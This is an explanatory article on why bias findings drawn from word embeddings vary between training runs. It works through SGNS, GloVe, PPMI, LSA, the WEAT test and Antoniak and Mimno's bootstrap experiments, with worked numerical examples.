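# Instability of bias findings in word embeddings, and grouping words into concepts as a remedy

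## Word embeddings, bias scores and the sources of random variation

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word. A computer program derives the numbers from which words occur near each other in a corpus (a collection of texts). Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "nurse" lies close to "doctor" and far from "gravel". Since about 2016, researchers have used these distances to measure social bias. If "nurse" lies closer to "she" than to "he", they interpret the difference as a sign of a stereotype in the texts, and sometimes in the minds of the people who wrote them.

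The inference works only if the distances reflect the texts and not random variation in one training run. Antoniak and Mimno (2018) showed in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* that distances can shift after retraining on a slightly different sample of documents from the same collection. Later researchers have cited that result as a reason to group related words into concepts and measure each group instead of single words. Whether grouping can help depends on the source of the variation.

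Newer language models compute a new vector for a word in every sentence, but embeddings with one fixed vector per word remain in use. Stanford NLP, for example, offers a set of GloVe vectors dated 2024. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, argued that fixed embeddings are better suited to small collections of text. A model already trained on other text may bring in outside associations, and a small collection has too little text to train such a model from scratch.

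### From text to vectors

Most training methods begin with a context window, a fixed number of words on either side of the current one. In "the nurse checked the chart", a window of two words gives "checked" four context words: "the", "nurse", "the" and "chart". The program slides the window along the corpus and collects millions of pairs, each made up of a word and one of its context words. It then compresses these pairs into perhaps 100 or 300 numbers per word.

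The individual coordinates of a word vector have no meaning on their own. Applying the same rotation to every vector in an embedding changes the coordinates but preserves the distances between words. Researchers therefore compare training runs using these distances, or lists of nearest neighbours (the words whose vectors lie closest to a given word), instead of raw coordinates.

Four training methods supply nearly all the evidence on stability, and chance enters each at a different point.

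Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS) became popular through a program called word2vec. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained vectors to predict the words around a given word. An exact prediction needs a sum over the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million words, so they substituted an easier task: telling a real word–context pair from a handful of fake ones. For a word w and a real context c, training pushes up the quantity

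log σ(c · w) + log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and n₁ to nₖ are the vectors of k words that the program draws at random. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 such draws useful for small corpora and 2 to 5 sufficient for large ones.

Almost every step of SGNS involves chance. The vectors start from random values, and the fake contexts are drawn at random. The program also randomly discards occurrences of frequent words, with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is a threshold of around 0.00001. A word that makes up one per cent of the text loses about 97 per cent of its occurrences this way, and a different 97 per cent in each run. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) points out that word2vec also picks the window size for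 each word at random, from 1 to the maximum, which some descriptions of the method omit. The program updates its vectors as it processes the corpus, so the order of the documents could also matter. Antoniak and Mimno expected early documents to have more influence than late ones.

GloVe, short for Global Vectors, counts first and fits afterwards. In the method of Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, the program fills a table X in which the entry Xᵢⱼ records how often word j occurs near word i, with a pair d words apart adding only 1/d to the count. It then searches for vectors that make this sum as small as possible:

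J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector for word j as a context word, the two b terms are adjustments for each word, and the weight f keeps very rare and very common pairs from dominating. The order of documents should hardly matter, since the table is complete before fitting begins. Results vary between runs because the starting values are random and the fitting procedure samples entries of the table at random. Pennington and colleagues note that when the table is symmetric, a word's two vectors are equivalent and differ only because they started from different random values. The GloVe program uses the sum of the two, which usually improved results a little.

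Factorised PPMI involves much less chance. PPMI stands for positive pointwise mutual information, a measure of how much more often two words occur together than their separate frequencies would predict. Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, describe the method in three steps. The program counts word–context pairs, converts each count into an association value, and compresses the resulting table. The association value is

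PPMI(w, c) = max( log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))], 0 )

Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 involve the word w and 2,000 the context c. If the two were unrelated, about 2 pairs would contain both. If 20 do, the ratio of actual to expected pairs is 10 and the value is log 10, or 2.3. A context that occurs only once in the corpus, next to w, has a ratio of 1,000 and a value of 6.9. Levy and colleagues call this tendency to give rare contexts high values a well-known shortcoming of the measure. In a small collection, it lets a single document have a large effect, since removing the only text that contains the rare word also removes the largest value in the row.

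The compression step uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the best approximation of a large table in a smaller number of dimensions. Ordinary SVD involves no randomness, so Hellrich and colleagues reason that any difference between two runs on an unchanged corpus must come from the random discarding of pairs during counting. If a researcher replaces the discarding with fractional counts, the runs agree perfectly. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, also makes runs agree, but only because each run discards the same pairs. The PPMI software that Antoniak and Mimno used had a fixed seed in its code, which they had to remove before they could observe any variation.

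Latent semantic analysis (LSA), the oldest of the four, counts words across whole documents rather than within a context window. Its table has a row for each word and a column for each document, so words that appear in the same documents come out as similar. The program gives more weight to words that are distinctive of a document, then compresses the table with SVD. The counting and weighting involve no randomness, but Antoniak and Mimno expected some variation from the compression because the software they chose computes the SVD with a randomised method.

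### Cosine similarity and the simple bias score

The usual measure of closeness between two word vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so the result depends only on their directions. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

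To obtain a bias score, a researcher picks seed words that represent two groups, such as "man" and "woman", and a target word whose bias is in question. The simplest score, in the form that Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, give it, is a subtraction:

bias(w) = cos(w, man) − cos(w, woman)

A positive score means the target word lies closer to "man". When there are several pairs of seed words, researchers usually average the scores. Other scoring rules sometimes give different results.

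As an invented example in two dimensions, let "man" be (0.96, 0.28), "woman" (0.28, 0.96) and "nurse" (0.60, 0.80). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their coordinates. For "nurse" and "man" it is 0.576 + 0.224 = 0.800, and for "nurse" and "woman" it is 0.168 + 0.768 = 0.936. The bias score is 0.800 − 0.936 = −0.136, which means that "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man".

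Suppose that retraining turns the vector for "nurse" by eight degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71), and leaves the other two in place. Both cosines are now 0.877. Neither has changed by more than 0.08, which might go unnoticed in a list of similar words, but the bias score has gone from −0.136 to zero. The score is more fragile than either cosine because it is a small difference between two large, similar numbers. Real vectors have more room to move and real studies use more seed words, so the example doesn't show how often this happens, which can only be determined by retraining.

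Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) argue in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that raw counts, such as how often "nurse" occurs beside "she", are easy to collect but misleading, because writers leave common assumptions unsaid. The phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", so a naive count would classify nursing as a male occupation. Embeddings draw on all the contexts of a word and can avoid this problem in some cases.

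Bolukbasi and colleagues wrote one of the two papers that founded the field. They used publicly available word2vec vectors trained on a Google News corpus to rank occupations along the line from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the male end. They then generated 150 analogies of the form "she is to x as he is to y" and showed each to ten crowd workers. For 29 of them, at least five workers saw a gender stereotype.

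### The Word Embedding Association Test

The second founding paper brought in a significance test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, later published in *Science*, modelled their method on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people sort words into paired categories. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) takes two equal-sized sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. Each target word w first receives its own score, the simple bias score with averages in place of single cosines:

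s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over b in B

The test statistic adds up the scores in X and subtracts those in Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

To judge whether the statistic is large, the researcher pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recomputes the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that produce a larger statistic than the original. Caliskan and colleagues describe a permutation of the attribute words in their text, but their formula divides the target words. They also report an effect size, which is the difference between the mean scores of X and Y, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words.

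If X contains "engineer" and "mechanic", with scores of 0.136 and 0.100, and Y contains "nurse" and "librarian", with scores of −0.136 and −0.050, the statistic is 0.236 + 0.186 = 0.422. The four words can be divided equally between X and Y in six ways, and the other five give 0.122, 0.050, −0.050, −0.122 and −0.422. The original division gives the largest value, but with only six divisions this is weak evidence. Several of the published tests use eight words on each side, which allows 12,870 divisions.

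Turning the vector for "nurse" by eight degrees again makes its score zero and lowers the statistic by about a third, to 0.286. The statistic is still the largest of the six divisions, so the p-value does not change. A test on a set of words can therefore stay just as significant when the finding about one of the words disappears. Neither the p-value nor the effect size shows how large the scores are. Both would be the same if every score were ten times smaller, because the p-value depends only on the ranking of the divisions and the effect size is a ratio.

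The permutation test varies only the assignment of the chosen target words to X and Y. The trained model, the corpus and the word lists stay fixed. A small p-value means that few random divisions of these words would give a bias score as large as the observed one. It does not measure how the score would change if someone retrained the model, replaced some of the documents, or picked eight other words for the same idea. Caliskan and colleagues warn that their p-values do not have the usual psychological interpretation, since the "subjects" of the experiment are words and not people.

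In GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) of web text, they found that male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 and a p-value below 0.001. Flower names lay closer to pleasant words than insect names did, and European-American names lay closer to them than African-American names did, as in the tests on people. When they repeated every test on the Google News vectors, all the effects were again significant, and the gender scores of occupations in the two embeddings correlated at 0.88. Bolukbasi and colleagues, using a different measure, found a correlation of 0.81 between the same two sources.

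This agreement is good evidence that the broad gender pattern did not arise by chance in one training run. However, it comes from two very large corpora, with one trained model for each. Caliskan and colleagues chose ready-made vectors partly so that others could reproduce their numbers, and anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file will get the same result. Du and colleagues borrow the phrase "fixed randomness" for this situation. The file preserves the outcome of one set of random draws, so repeating the calculation cannot show what result another set would have given.

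### Two uses of embeddings

How much the variation matters depends on what the vectors are used for. Antoniak and Mimno distinguish a downstream-centred (more plainly, task-centred) use, in which vectors are components of a language system, from a corpus-centred use, in which they are evidence about the people who wrote the corpus. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) makes the same distinction between performing tasks and analysing language.

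In task-centred work, developers train on as much text as they can get and care little where it came from. They judge the vectors by how well the finished system performs, and treat bias as a defect. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science student that returns two web pages, identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. The search engine ranks John's page higher because the vectors for computing terms lie closer to male names. To correct this, they used principal components to help find a gender direction, then removed it from words that ought to be neutral.

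In corpus-centred work, a historian or social scientist trains vectors on one court's opinions or one newspaper's articles and treats biased associations as evidence of how the writers thought, rather than as a defect. Antoniak and Mimno illustrate this with the nearest neighbours of "marijuana" in three collections. In *New York Times* sports articles, the list includes "testing", "steroid" and "suspensions". On a Reddit science forum, it includes "tobacco" and "caffeine". In the opinions of a US federal appeals court, it includes "cocaine", "heroin", "kilograms" and "distribute". Each list comes from a single trained model, and Antoniak and Mimno use the example to ask whether a second model would support the same conclusion, such as that the judges regard marijuana as a hard drug and the forum's users do not.

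Instability does more damage when researchers use embeddings to study a collection of texts than when developers use them to build a system. Hellrich and colleagues write that interpretations in such studies "will depend on the luck of the draw". The collections are small. The music articles that Antoniak and Mimno took from one year of the *New York Times* come to about 2.6 million words, against the 840 billion tokens behind the WEAT results. Researchers also cannot enlarge a fixed body of text, such as the books of the eighteenth century. Their conclusions often rest on fine distinctions, such as which of two words ranks higher or whether a gap is wider in one newspaper than in another. A developer whose vectors came out badly will see the system perform worse, but a historian has no later test that would reveal the error, and the word list from an unlucky run looks as plausible as any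 other.

Random variation can affect task-centred users too. If the gap between "John" and "Mary" differs from run to run, the ranking of their pages may also differ, and an average measure of search quality would probably not show this. But the developer at least has a measure of success that does not depend on the vectors, which the corpus-centred researcher usually lacks.

### What can change between two runs

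Two researchers who set out to measure the same bias in the same collection can differ in five respects.

- The random seed. It governs the starting values, the fake contexts, the discarded words and whatever else a method leaves to chance. Its influence is wide in SGNS, narrower in GloVe, and confined to a single step in factorised PPMI and LSA.
- The order of the documents. This is mainly a concern for SGNS, which learns as it reads. The other three methods build a complete table first.
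- The documents included. A collection is itself a sample of what its authors wrote or might have written, and it reflects what someone happened to keep, digitise or leave out. Every method is exposed to this, including one with no randomness of its own. A researcher can imitate the effect with a bootstrap sample, made by drawing documents with replacement until there are as many as in the original.
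- The training settings, among them the width of the window, the number of dimensions and the threshold for discarding frequent words. Levy and colleagues found that changing one setting often improved performance on standard tests more than switching to a better algorithm did. Papers do not always mention such settings, and many users simply accept a program's defaults.
- The researcher's word lists. Even within one paper these vary. Caliskan and colleagues represented women by "female, woman, girl, sister, she, her, hers, daughter" when they tested mathematics against the arts, and put "mother", "aunt" and "grandmother" in place of "female", "woman" and "girl" when they tested science against the arts. Both lists came from earlier psychological studies, and both gave the expected result. According to *Bad Seeds*, researchers sometimes run permutation tests on their seed words but rarely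 compare one list with another.

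## Antoniak and Mimno's retraining experiment

Antoniak and Mimno designed their experiment to separate the effects of the random seed, the order of the documents and the choice of documents. They trained the same four methods on the same collections many times and recorded how much the cosine similarities changed. Changing the order of the documents made almost no difference. Changing which documents were included made the similarities less stable with all four methods, an effect that a researcher who only reruns a program on an unchanged corpus will not see.

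### The collections

Antoniak and Mimno wanted collections that a historian or social scientist might study, so they chose public ones with identifiable authors, much smaller than the Wikipedia and news archives that developers usually train on. Two contained five years of opinions from US federal courts of appeals, one from the 4th Circuit and one from the 9th, which covers the west coast. Two contained *New York Times* articles from 2000, one on sports and one on music. The last two contained posts from 2007 to 2014 on the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians, where users ask questions about science and history. Each opinion, article or original post counted as one document.

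| Corpus | Documents | Average words per document | Different words | Total words (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYT Sports | 8,786 | 708 | 12,475 | 6.2 |
| NYT Music | 3,666 | 715 | 9,762 | 2.6 |
| AskScience | 331,635 | 44 | 16,901 | 14.6 |
| AskHistorians | 63,578 | 66 | 9,384 | 4.2 |
| 4th Circuit | 5,368 | 2,281 | 16,639 | 12.2 |
| 9th Circuit | 9,729 | 2,108 | 22,146 | 20.5 |

Each total in the last column is the number of documents multiplied by their average length. The 9th Circuit collection is the largest by this measure, but it consists of fewer than 10,000 long documents. AskScience has somewhat less text, spread over more than 330,000 short posts.

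Before training, Antoniak and Mimno lowercased the text and removed numbers, punctuation and words that occurred fewer than 20 times. They also deleted duplicate documents, because the bootstrap creates its own duplicates. To test the effect of corpus size, they made a smaller version of each corpus from the first 20 per cent of its documents, which leaves only about 730 articles for NYT Music. To test the effect of document length, they also split the texts into sentences and treated each one as a separate unit.

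All four methods (LSA, SGNS, GloVe and factorised PPMI) produced vectors of 100 numbers, and the three that use a context window used a five-word window. The researchers chose default or popular values for the other settings. They left a full comparison of settings to later work, so some of the variation they found may come from the defaults.

### Fixed, shuffled and bootstrap runs

In the *fixed* setting, the training data contains every document once, in the same chronological order for every model, so any difference between two models must come from the method's own random choices. The *shuffled* setting also includes every document once, but in a new random order for each model. The *bootstrap* setting uses a new bootstrap sample of the documents for each model.

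With a corpus of three documents, A, B and C, three fixed runs would all use A B C. Three shuffled runs might use A C B, B A C and C B A. Three bootstrap runs might use B A A, C A B and B B B, so the last model would be trained only on three copies of B. *Word Embeddings* (2020), a later study of stability and changes in word meaning, reuses the three settings with vectors in several languages.

A real corpus never shrinks to a single document in this way, but the bootstrap still changes it a good deal. When the program draws N times from N documents, the chance that a given document misses every draw is

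(1 − 1/N)ᴺ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

for any N of realistic size. Each bootstrap sample therefore lacks more than a third of the original documents and contains many of the others two or more times. Antoniak and Mimno write in their abstract of "small changes in the training corpus", which is a generous description of this procedure.

Statisticians accept such large changes because the spread of a result over many bootstrap samples approximates the spread that a researcher would see after collecting new samples of the same size from the same source. The approximation assumes that the documents are independent, but articles about the same baseball season are not, and neither are successive opinions in one long dispute.

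Antoniak and Mimno treat a corpus as a sample, even if it contains every opinion a court issued in five years. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about the judges, who would have written other opinions had other cases reached them. If a claim is only about the opinions in the corpus, there is no reason to imagine a different corpus. The bootstrap results are still relevant to a reader who prefers this narrower view, because an association that disappears when a handful of opinions drop out comes from those opinions rather than the court as a whole.

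### What they measured

Antoniak and Mimno took their query words, the words whose neighbours they examined, from the collections themselves. For each corpus, they trained a topic model with latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words into themes based on which words occur in the same documents. They then selected 20 words with a high probability in the model. This should favour words that are central to a collection, so the instability they found is unlikely to be limited to obscure words.

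Antoniak and Mimno trained 50 models for every combination of method, setting and corpus, or 3,600 models in total, not counting those trained on the smaller corpora or on texts cut into sentences. In each model, they computed the cosine similarity between every query word and every other word in the vocabulary. For each pair of words, they took the mean and the standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) over the 50 models.

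Even when the standard deviation is small, the order of a word's neighbours can change from one model to another if their cosines are close. Suppose, as an invented example, that five models give cosines of 0.62, 0.58, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.64 between "marijuana" and "heroin". The mean is 0.62 and the standard deviation is about 0.03, which is small on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose also that the cosine between "marijuana" and "cocaine" has a mean of 0.60 and the same standard deviation. If the two cosines vary independently and follow a bell curve, "cocaine" will rank above "heroin" in about three models out of ten.

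To compare whole lists, Antoniak and Mimno used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two lists share by the number of different words in the two lists combined:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Scores range from 0, for lists with no words in common, to 1, for lists with all the same words. Two ten-word lists that share half their words score only 0.33, because the lists contain 15 different words in total and share 5 of them. The measure ignores order, so a list and its reverse score 1.

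All these measurements are of the similarity between one query word and one other word. Researchers who cite the experiment as a reason to group words into concepts are therefore extending its results to groups of words, which these measurements do not cover.

### Results by method and setting

Antoniak and Mimno averaged the standard deviations over the query words. GloVe and LSA gave the most stable similarities when the documents stayed the same, in either fixed or shuffled order. Factorised PPMI gave the least stable similarities in all three settings. Moving from the fixed to the bootstrap setting raised the standard deviation for every method, though less for PPMI than for the others.

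Document order hardly mattered, even for SGNS, where Antoniak and Mimno had expected an effect. In their results for "marijuana", the fixed and shuffled settings produced almost the same amount of variation. They conclude that none of the four methods is sensitive to order. A historian therefore need not worry about whether a newspaper archive is sorted by date or by section.

GloVe and LSA varied little in the fixed setting, but that does not show their results are reliable. Training GloVe five times on the same articles tests only the effect of the program's random choices. A researcher could find nearly the same neighbours each time and still have a result that depends on a few documents, because every run includes them. In the experiment, this dependence appeared only when the bootstrap removed some documents and repeated others.

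PPMI's similarities were already unstable in the fixed setting and became only slightly less stable under the bootstrap. Antoniak and Mimno attribute the instability in the fixed setting to the random discarding of frequent words, which produced about as much variation as the bootstrap did. The small difference between the two settings is therefore not evidence that PPMI resists changes in the corpus.

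The discarding rule from the previous section explains why the effect is so strong in a small corpus. The rule was designed for billions of words, and it keeps every occurrence of a word only if the word's share of the text is below a threshold, here 0.00001. In the 2.6 million words of NYT Music, that means 26 occurrences or fewer. A word with 260 occurrences is not common, but its share is 0.0001, so it loses about 68 per cent of them. Each model is trained on a different set of about 80 occurrences, and much of the small corpus's limited evidence is discarded.

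These differences do not show which method is better, since a method could produce the same poor result every time. Antoniak and Mimno state that they make no claim that one algorithm is better than another.

The ranked lists of nearest neighbours also changed between models, so the similarities in a model were not all rising or falling together. In the AskHistorians corpus, the Jaccard similarity of the lists followed the same pattern as the standard deviations. It was lowest under the bootstrap, for both the two nearest and the ten nearest neighbours, and PPMI again showed the smallest change. For the query word "men", even the top two neighbours could trade places between models, and a word in fourth place could drop out of the top ten. Antoniak and Mimno found the same thing when they averaged over all the query words. Lower-ranked neighbours moved more, as one would expect, but a word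 near the top of one model's list could be absent from another's.

### The neighbours of "pregnancy"

The paper's best-known example is the word "pregnancy" in 9th Circuit opinions. Antoniak and Mimno print its ten nearest neighbours from seven SGNS models, each trained on a bootstrap sample of whole opinions from the full corpus. Three of the seven lists are enough to show the instability.

| Rank | Run 1 | Run 5 | Run 7 |
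|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | viability | trimester | abdomen |
| 2 | pregnancies | surgery | tenure |
| 3 | abortion | incarceration | stepfather |
| 4 | abortions | visit | wife |
| 5 | fetus | arrival | groin |
| 6 | gestation | pain | throat |
| 7 | surgery | headaches | grandmother |
| 8 | expiration | birthday | daughter |
| 9 | sudden | neck | panic |
| 10 | fetal | tenure | jaw |

A researcher who had trained only the first model could report that 9th Circuit judges think of pregnancy mainly in terms of abortion and fetal viability. Few readers would question this conclusion, since it fits decades of American legal argument. With only the fifth model, the same researcher could report that the judges associate pregnancy with prisons and family visits. This would seem like a discovery, and a list of words would support it just as easily. The seventh model's list, which includes relatives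 and injured body parts, would suit a paper on domestic violence.

The problem is partly how people interpret such lists. "Incarceration" is only third in Run 5, below "trimester" and "surgery", and only two or three of the ten words support the prison interpretation. A reader looking for a theme overlooks "birthday" and "neck". Readers would still do this if the lists were stable, but unstable lists give them new words to interpret with every model.

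Run 7 has no words in common with Runs 1, 2 or 4, so its Jaccard similarity with each of them is zero. Across all 21 pairs of the seven lists, the average number of shared words is 2.3 and the average Jaccard similarity is about 0.15. The 70 entries in the lists contain 40 different words. No word appears in more than four lists, and only "abortion", "surgery", "visit" and "tenure" appear in four.

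In a talk about the paper, Antoniak and Mimno gave a similar example from the same collection, the word "abortion". One model placed it near words for dates, viability and surgery, another near jails, visits and pain, and a third near family members and body parts.

The lists for other words varied much less. Antoniak and Mimno also print seven lists for "evolution", from GloVe models trained on bootstrap samples of AskScience. "Selection" comes first in all seven, and "natural", "evolutionary" and "convergent" appear in every list. Two lists share 7.6 words on average, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.62. The two least similar lists for "evolution" share six words, as many as the two most similar lists for "pregnancy".

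More specific conclusions about "evolution" would still be risky. Its broad association with natural selection remains through every change of documents, but its association with humans depends on the model. Run 3 has "human" and "humans" in second and third place, which might suggest that the forum's users think of evolution chiefly as a story about people, though Run 1 includes neither word.

The two examples differ in method, collection and query word, so it is impossible to tell from them which of these made "pregnancy" less stable. Yet the less stable result came from the collection with the most text. Its 20 million words did not prevent the instability, probably because they come from a limited number of very long documents.

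### Bursty words and long documents

Linguists call a word *bursty* if it is rare in a collection as a whole but frequent in a few of its documents. A defendant's name is a typical example, since it may occur on every page of one court opinion and nowhere else.

Suppose a corpus contains 5,000 opinions. The name "Kowalczyk" occurs 100 times, all in one opinion, while the word "hitherto" occurs once in each of 100 opinions. The full corpus contains the same amount of evidence about each word.

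In a bootstrap sample, the number of occurrences of "Kowalczyk" depends entirely on how often the program draws that one opinion. The count is 0 in about 37 per cent of samples, 100 in another 37 per cent, 200 in 18 per cent, and 300 or more in 8 per cent. For "hitherto", gains and losses of single occurrences largely cancel out, so the count lies between 70 and 130 in nearly all samples. The standard deviation of the count is about 100 for "Kowalczyk" and 10 for "hitherto".

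If the program instead draws sentences rather than opinions, and each of the 100 occurrences of "Kowalczyk" is in a different sentence, the name's count stays close to 100, just as the count of "hitherto" does. The chance that none of those sentences is drawn is negligible.

Query words such as "pregnancy" are not this bursty, but their contexts may be. Suppose "pregnancy" occurs 400 times in the corpus, including 80 times in one long opinion about a teacher who lost her post, and "tenure" and "kindergarten" occur throughout that opinion. The opinion supplies about 20 per cent of the contexts for "pregnancy" if a bootstrap sample contains it once, about a third if the sample contains it twice, and none if the sample omits it. The vector for "pregnancy" will therefore move towards the vocabulary of schools in some models and away from it in others. "Tenure", "kindergarten" and "workday" do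 occur in the seven published lists, and they look like traces of particular cases, though this is a guess from the words alone.

The results fit this explanation. Antoniak and Mimno found more variation when they bootstrapped whole documents than when they bootstrapped sentences. They also found more variation with the smaller versions of the corpora than with the full ones. Each document makes up a larger share of a small corpus, so its presence or absence has more effect on the vectors.

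The smaller version in the size comparison is the first fifth of the documents, which were in chronological order, so it covers a shorter and earlier period as well as containing less text. A narrower range of subjects could make the similarities either more or less stable. A random fifth would have isolated the effect of size.

Drawing sentences instead of whole cases makes the results look more stable, but that is not a reason to prefer it. Sentences from one opinion share a subject, a set of facts and often an author, so treating them as independent overstates how much evidence the corpus contains. Testing whether a finding would hold for a different set of cases requires redrawing the cases. Comparing the two methods shows where the variation comes from.

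Resampling documents misses some kinds of uncertainty. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (2024), which introduces a different way to calculate error margins for GloVe vectors, points out that a rare word used in the same way in many documents may vary little under the bootstrap. Its counts are similar in each sample but sparse, and the model may fit them badly every time. Conversely, if a word is very common in only a few documents, its vector may fit the full corpus well and still change greatly when most of those documents drop out. A small spread over bootstrap samples therefore means that a similarity does not depend on particular documents, but not that the corpus contains enough evidence about the word.

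### What they recommend

Antoniak and Mimno recommend that users "never rely on single embedding models for distance calculations" and instead average over multiple bootstrap samples, especially when the corpus is small. The researcher draws a bootstrap sample of the documents, trains a model on it, computes the similarities of interest, and repeats these steps with a new sample. The published result should include the mean and variability of each similarity. In their talk, Antoniak and Mimno said that about 20 samples are needed.

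Antoniak and Mimno say they do not want the "artificially stable embeddings" that a fixed random seed would produce, even though fixing the seed would be an easier way to make results repeatable. They want to find out how much confidence to place in a similarity, and a fixed seed hides the information they need for that.

Antoniak and Mimno report that averaging across models gave stable results in every case they tested. After about 20 models, adding more should change the average little. The individual models still disagree as much as before, so the researcher has to publish the spread along with the mean. If the typical deviation is 0.03, the researcher can rank an average similarity of 0.62 above one of 0.40, but has little support for ranking it above one of 0.60.

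The paper is not entirely consistent about how serious the problem is. In the introduction, Antoniak and Mimno argue that the variation is enough to "call the whole method into question", though they admit there is no clear standard for how much is acceptable. They conclude more mildly that differences in word association are measurable and often significant, but that small differences in cosine similarity are unreliable, especially in small corpora. The milder version fits the evidence better, because a method that deserved outright rejection would not have made "selection" the nearest neighbour of "evolution" in all seven printed lists.

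Following the recommendation takes more computing time, since the researcher must train about 20 models instead of one. *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* describes the document bootstrap as computationally intensive and offers its own method partly as a less demanding alternative. Most users cannot repeatedly train vectors on hundreds of billions of words, and they do not have the original text anyway. Repeated training is far more manageable for a few thousand newspaper articles, and small collections like these need it most.

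## Which words are unstable, and why

Antoniak and Mimno examined 20 query words in each collection, too few to explain why the neighbours of "evolution" were stable while those of "pregnancy" were not. Other researchers have retrained embeddings and compared the neighbours of thousands of words. Rare words tend to be less stable, as do words with many neighbours at nearly the same distance. The training method and the subject of the texts also affect stability. The studies disagree about how much word frequency matters, partly because they compare different kinds of models.

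### Training length and random starting points

In *Bad Company*, Hellrich and Hahn (2016) asked whether historians could safely use nearest neighbours to trace changes in word meaning. They trained skip-gram models on English fiction and German books from Google Books, with separate models for 1900–1904 and 2005–2009. For each combination of settings, they trained three models identically and counted the words whose nearest neighbour was the same in all three.

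With SGNS, one pass through the English fiction of 1900–1904 produced agreement on only 11 per cent of words. The figure rose to 33 per cent after five passes and 40 per cent after ten. In the much larger 2005–2009 collection, agreement rose from 36 per cent after one pass to 57 per cent after ten. The extra training also made the older collection's vectors more accurate, raising their correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.45 to 0.51.

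Longer training helps because SGNS moves a word's vector only slightly from its random starting point with each context word. Suppose a word occurs ten times and the maximum window is five words on each side. The word has 100 context words, but SGNS varies the window size at random, so one pass uses only about 60 of them, even before it discards any frequent words. Sixty small adjustments may leave the vector close to its starting point, and the next run will start from a different point and use a different 60 context words. Ten passes make about 600 adjustments and include most of the context words at least once. A word with 1,000 occurrences receives about 6,000 adjustments in the first pass alone, so random differences in sampling largely cancel out.

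Agreement on the single nearest neighbour is a strict standard, and some disagreements are harmless. For "guess", the nearest neighbour was "reckon" in two of the models and "suppose" in the third, which mean nearly the same thing. For "romantic", the nearest neighbours in the three models were "lazzaroni" (a historical name for the poor of Naples), "fanciful" and "melancholies". A historian could build a different account of romance in Edwardian fiction on each. "Romantic" is in the 94th percentile of word frequency in that collection, so a lack of examples cannot fully explain the disagreement.

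### Word frequency

Pierrejean and Tanguy, in *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, trained five SGNS models on each of four collections: the British National Corpus, a web collection of about 3 billion words, and two sets of scientific papers, on computational linguistics and biology. They measured the share of a word's 25 nearest neighbours that changed between two models. The average ranged from 16 to 22 per cent. This share varied about twice as much between words (a standard deviation of 0.09) as between pairs of models (0.04), so instability depends more on the word than on which two models are compared.

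Frequent nouns tended to vary less than rare ones. The rank correlation between frequency and variation was −0.15 in the British National Corpus, about −0.27 in the web and biology collections, and −0.42 in the computational linguistics papers. A negative correlation means that variation falls as frequency rises, although the paper's text states that less frequent words vary less. However, very rare and very common words both varied more than those in between. Very common words may vary because they occur in so many kinds of sentence that no small group of neighbours stands out.

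*Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* concludes instead that frequency is not a major factor. The researchers defined stability as the percentage of a word's ten nearest neighbours that two models share. They trained word2vec, GloVe and PPMI models on seven collections: five sections of the *New York Times*, the five sections combined, and the proceedings of the European Parliament. They then used a regression to predict stability from properties of the word, the texts and the method, covering 2,521 words and nearly 28 million comparisons between models. The regression explained 30 per cent of the variation in stability with or without word frequency as a predictor, and frequency alone explained less than 1 per cent.

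Several features of the design could make frequency look less important than it is. The analysis covers only the 2,521 words that occur in all seven collections, which excludes many of the rarest. Many comparisons are between models that differ in method or subject matter, and these differences may hide the effect of frequency. The regression also fits a straight line, so it cannot capture a pattern in which both very rare and very common words are unstable.

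The two largest weights in the regression belong to the position at which a word first appears in the training text, and words that first appear later are less stable. This position partly reflects frequency, because common words tend to appear early. In a collection of 20,000 sentences, a word found in one sentence out of 100 will typically appear within the first 1 per cent of the text, while a word found in one out of 2,000 may not appear until a tenth of the way through. The researchers conclude that the order of the text matters, but some of this apparent effect is probably due to frequency, especially since Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling the documents made almost no difference.

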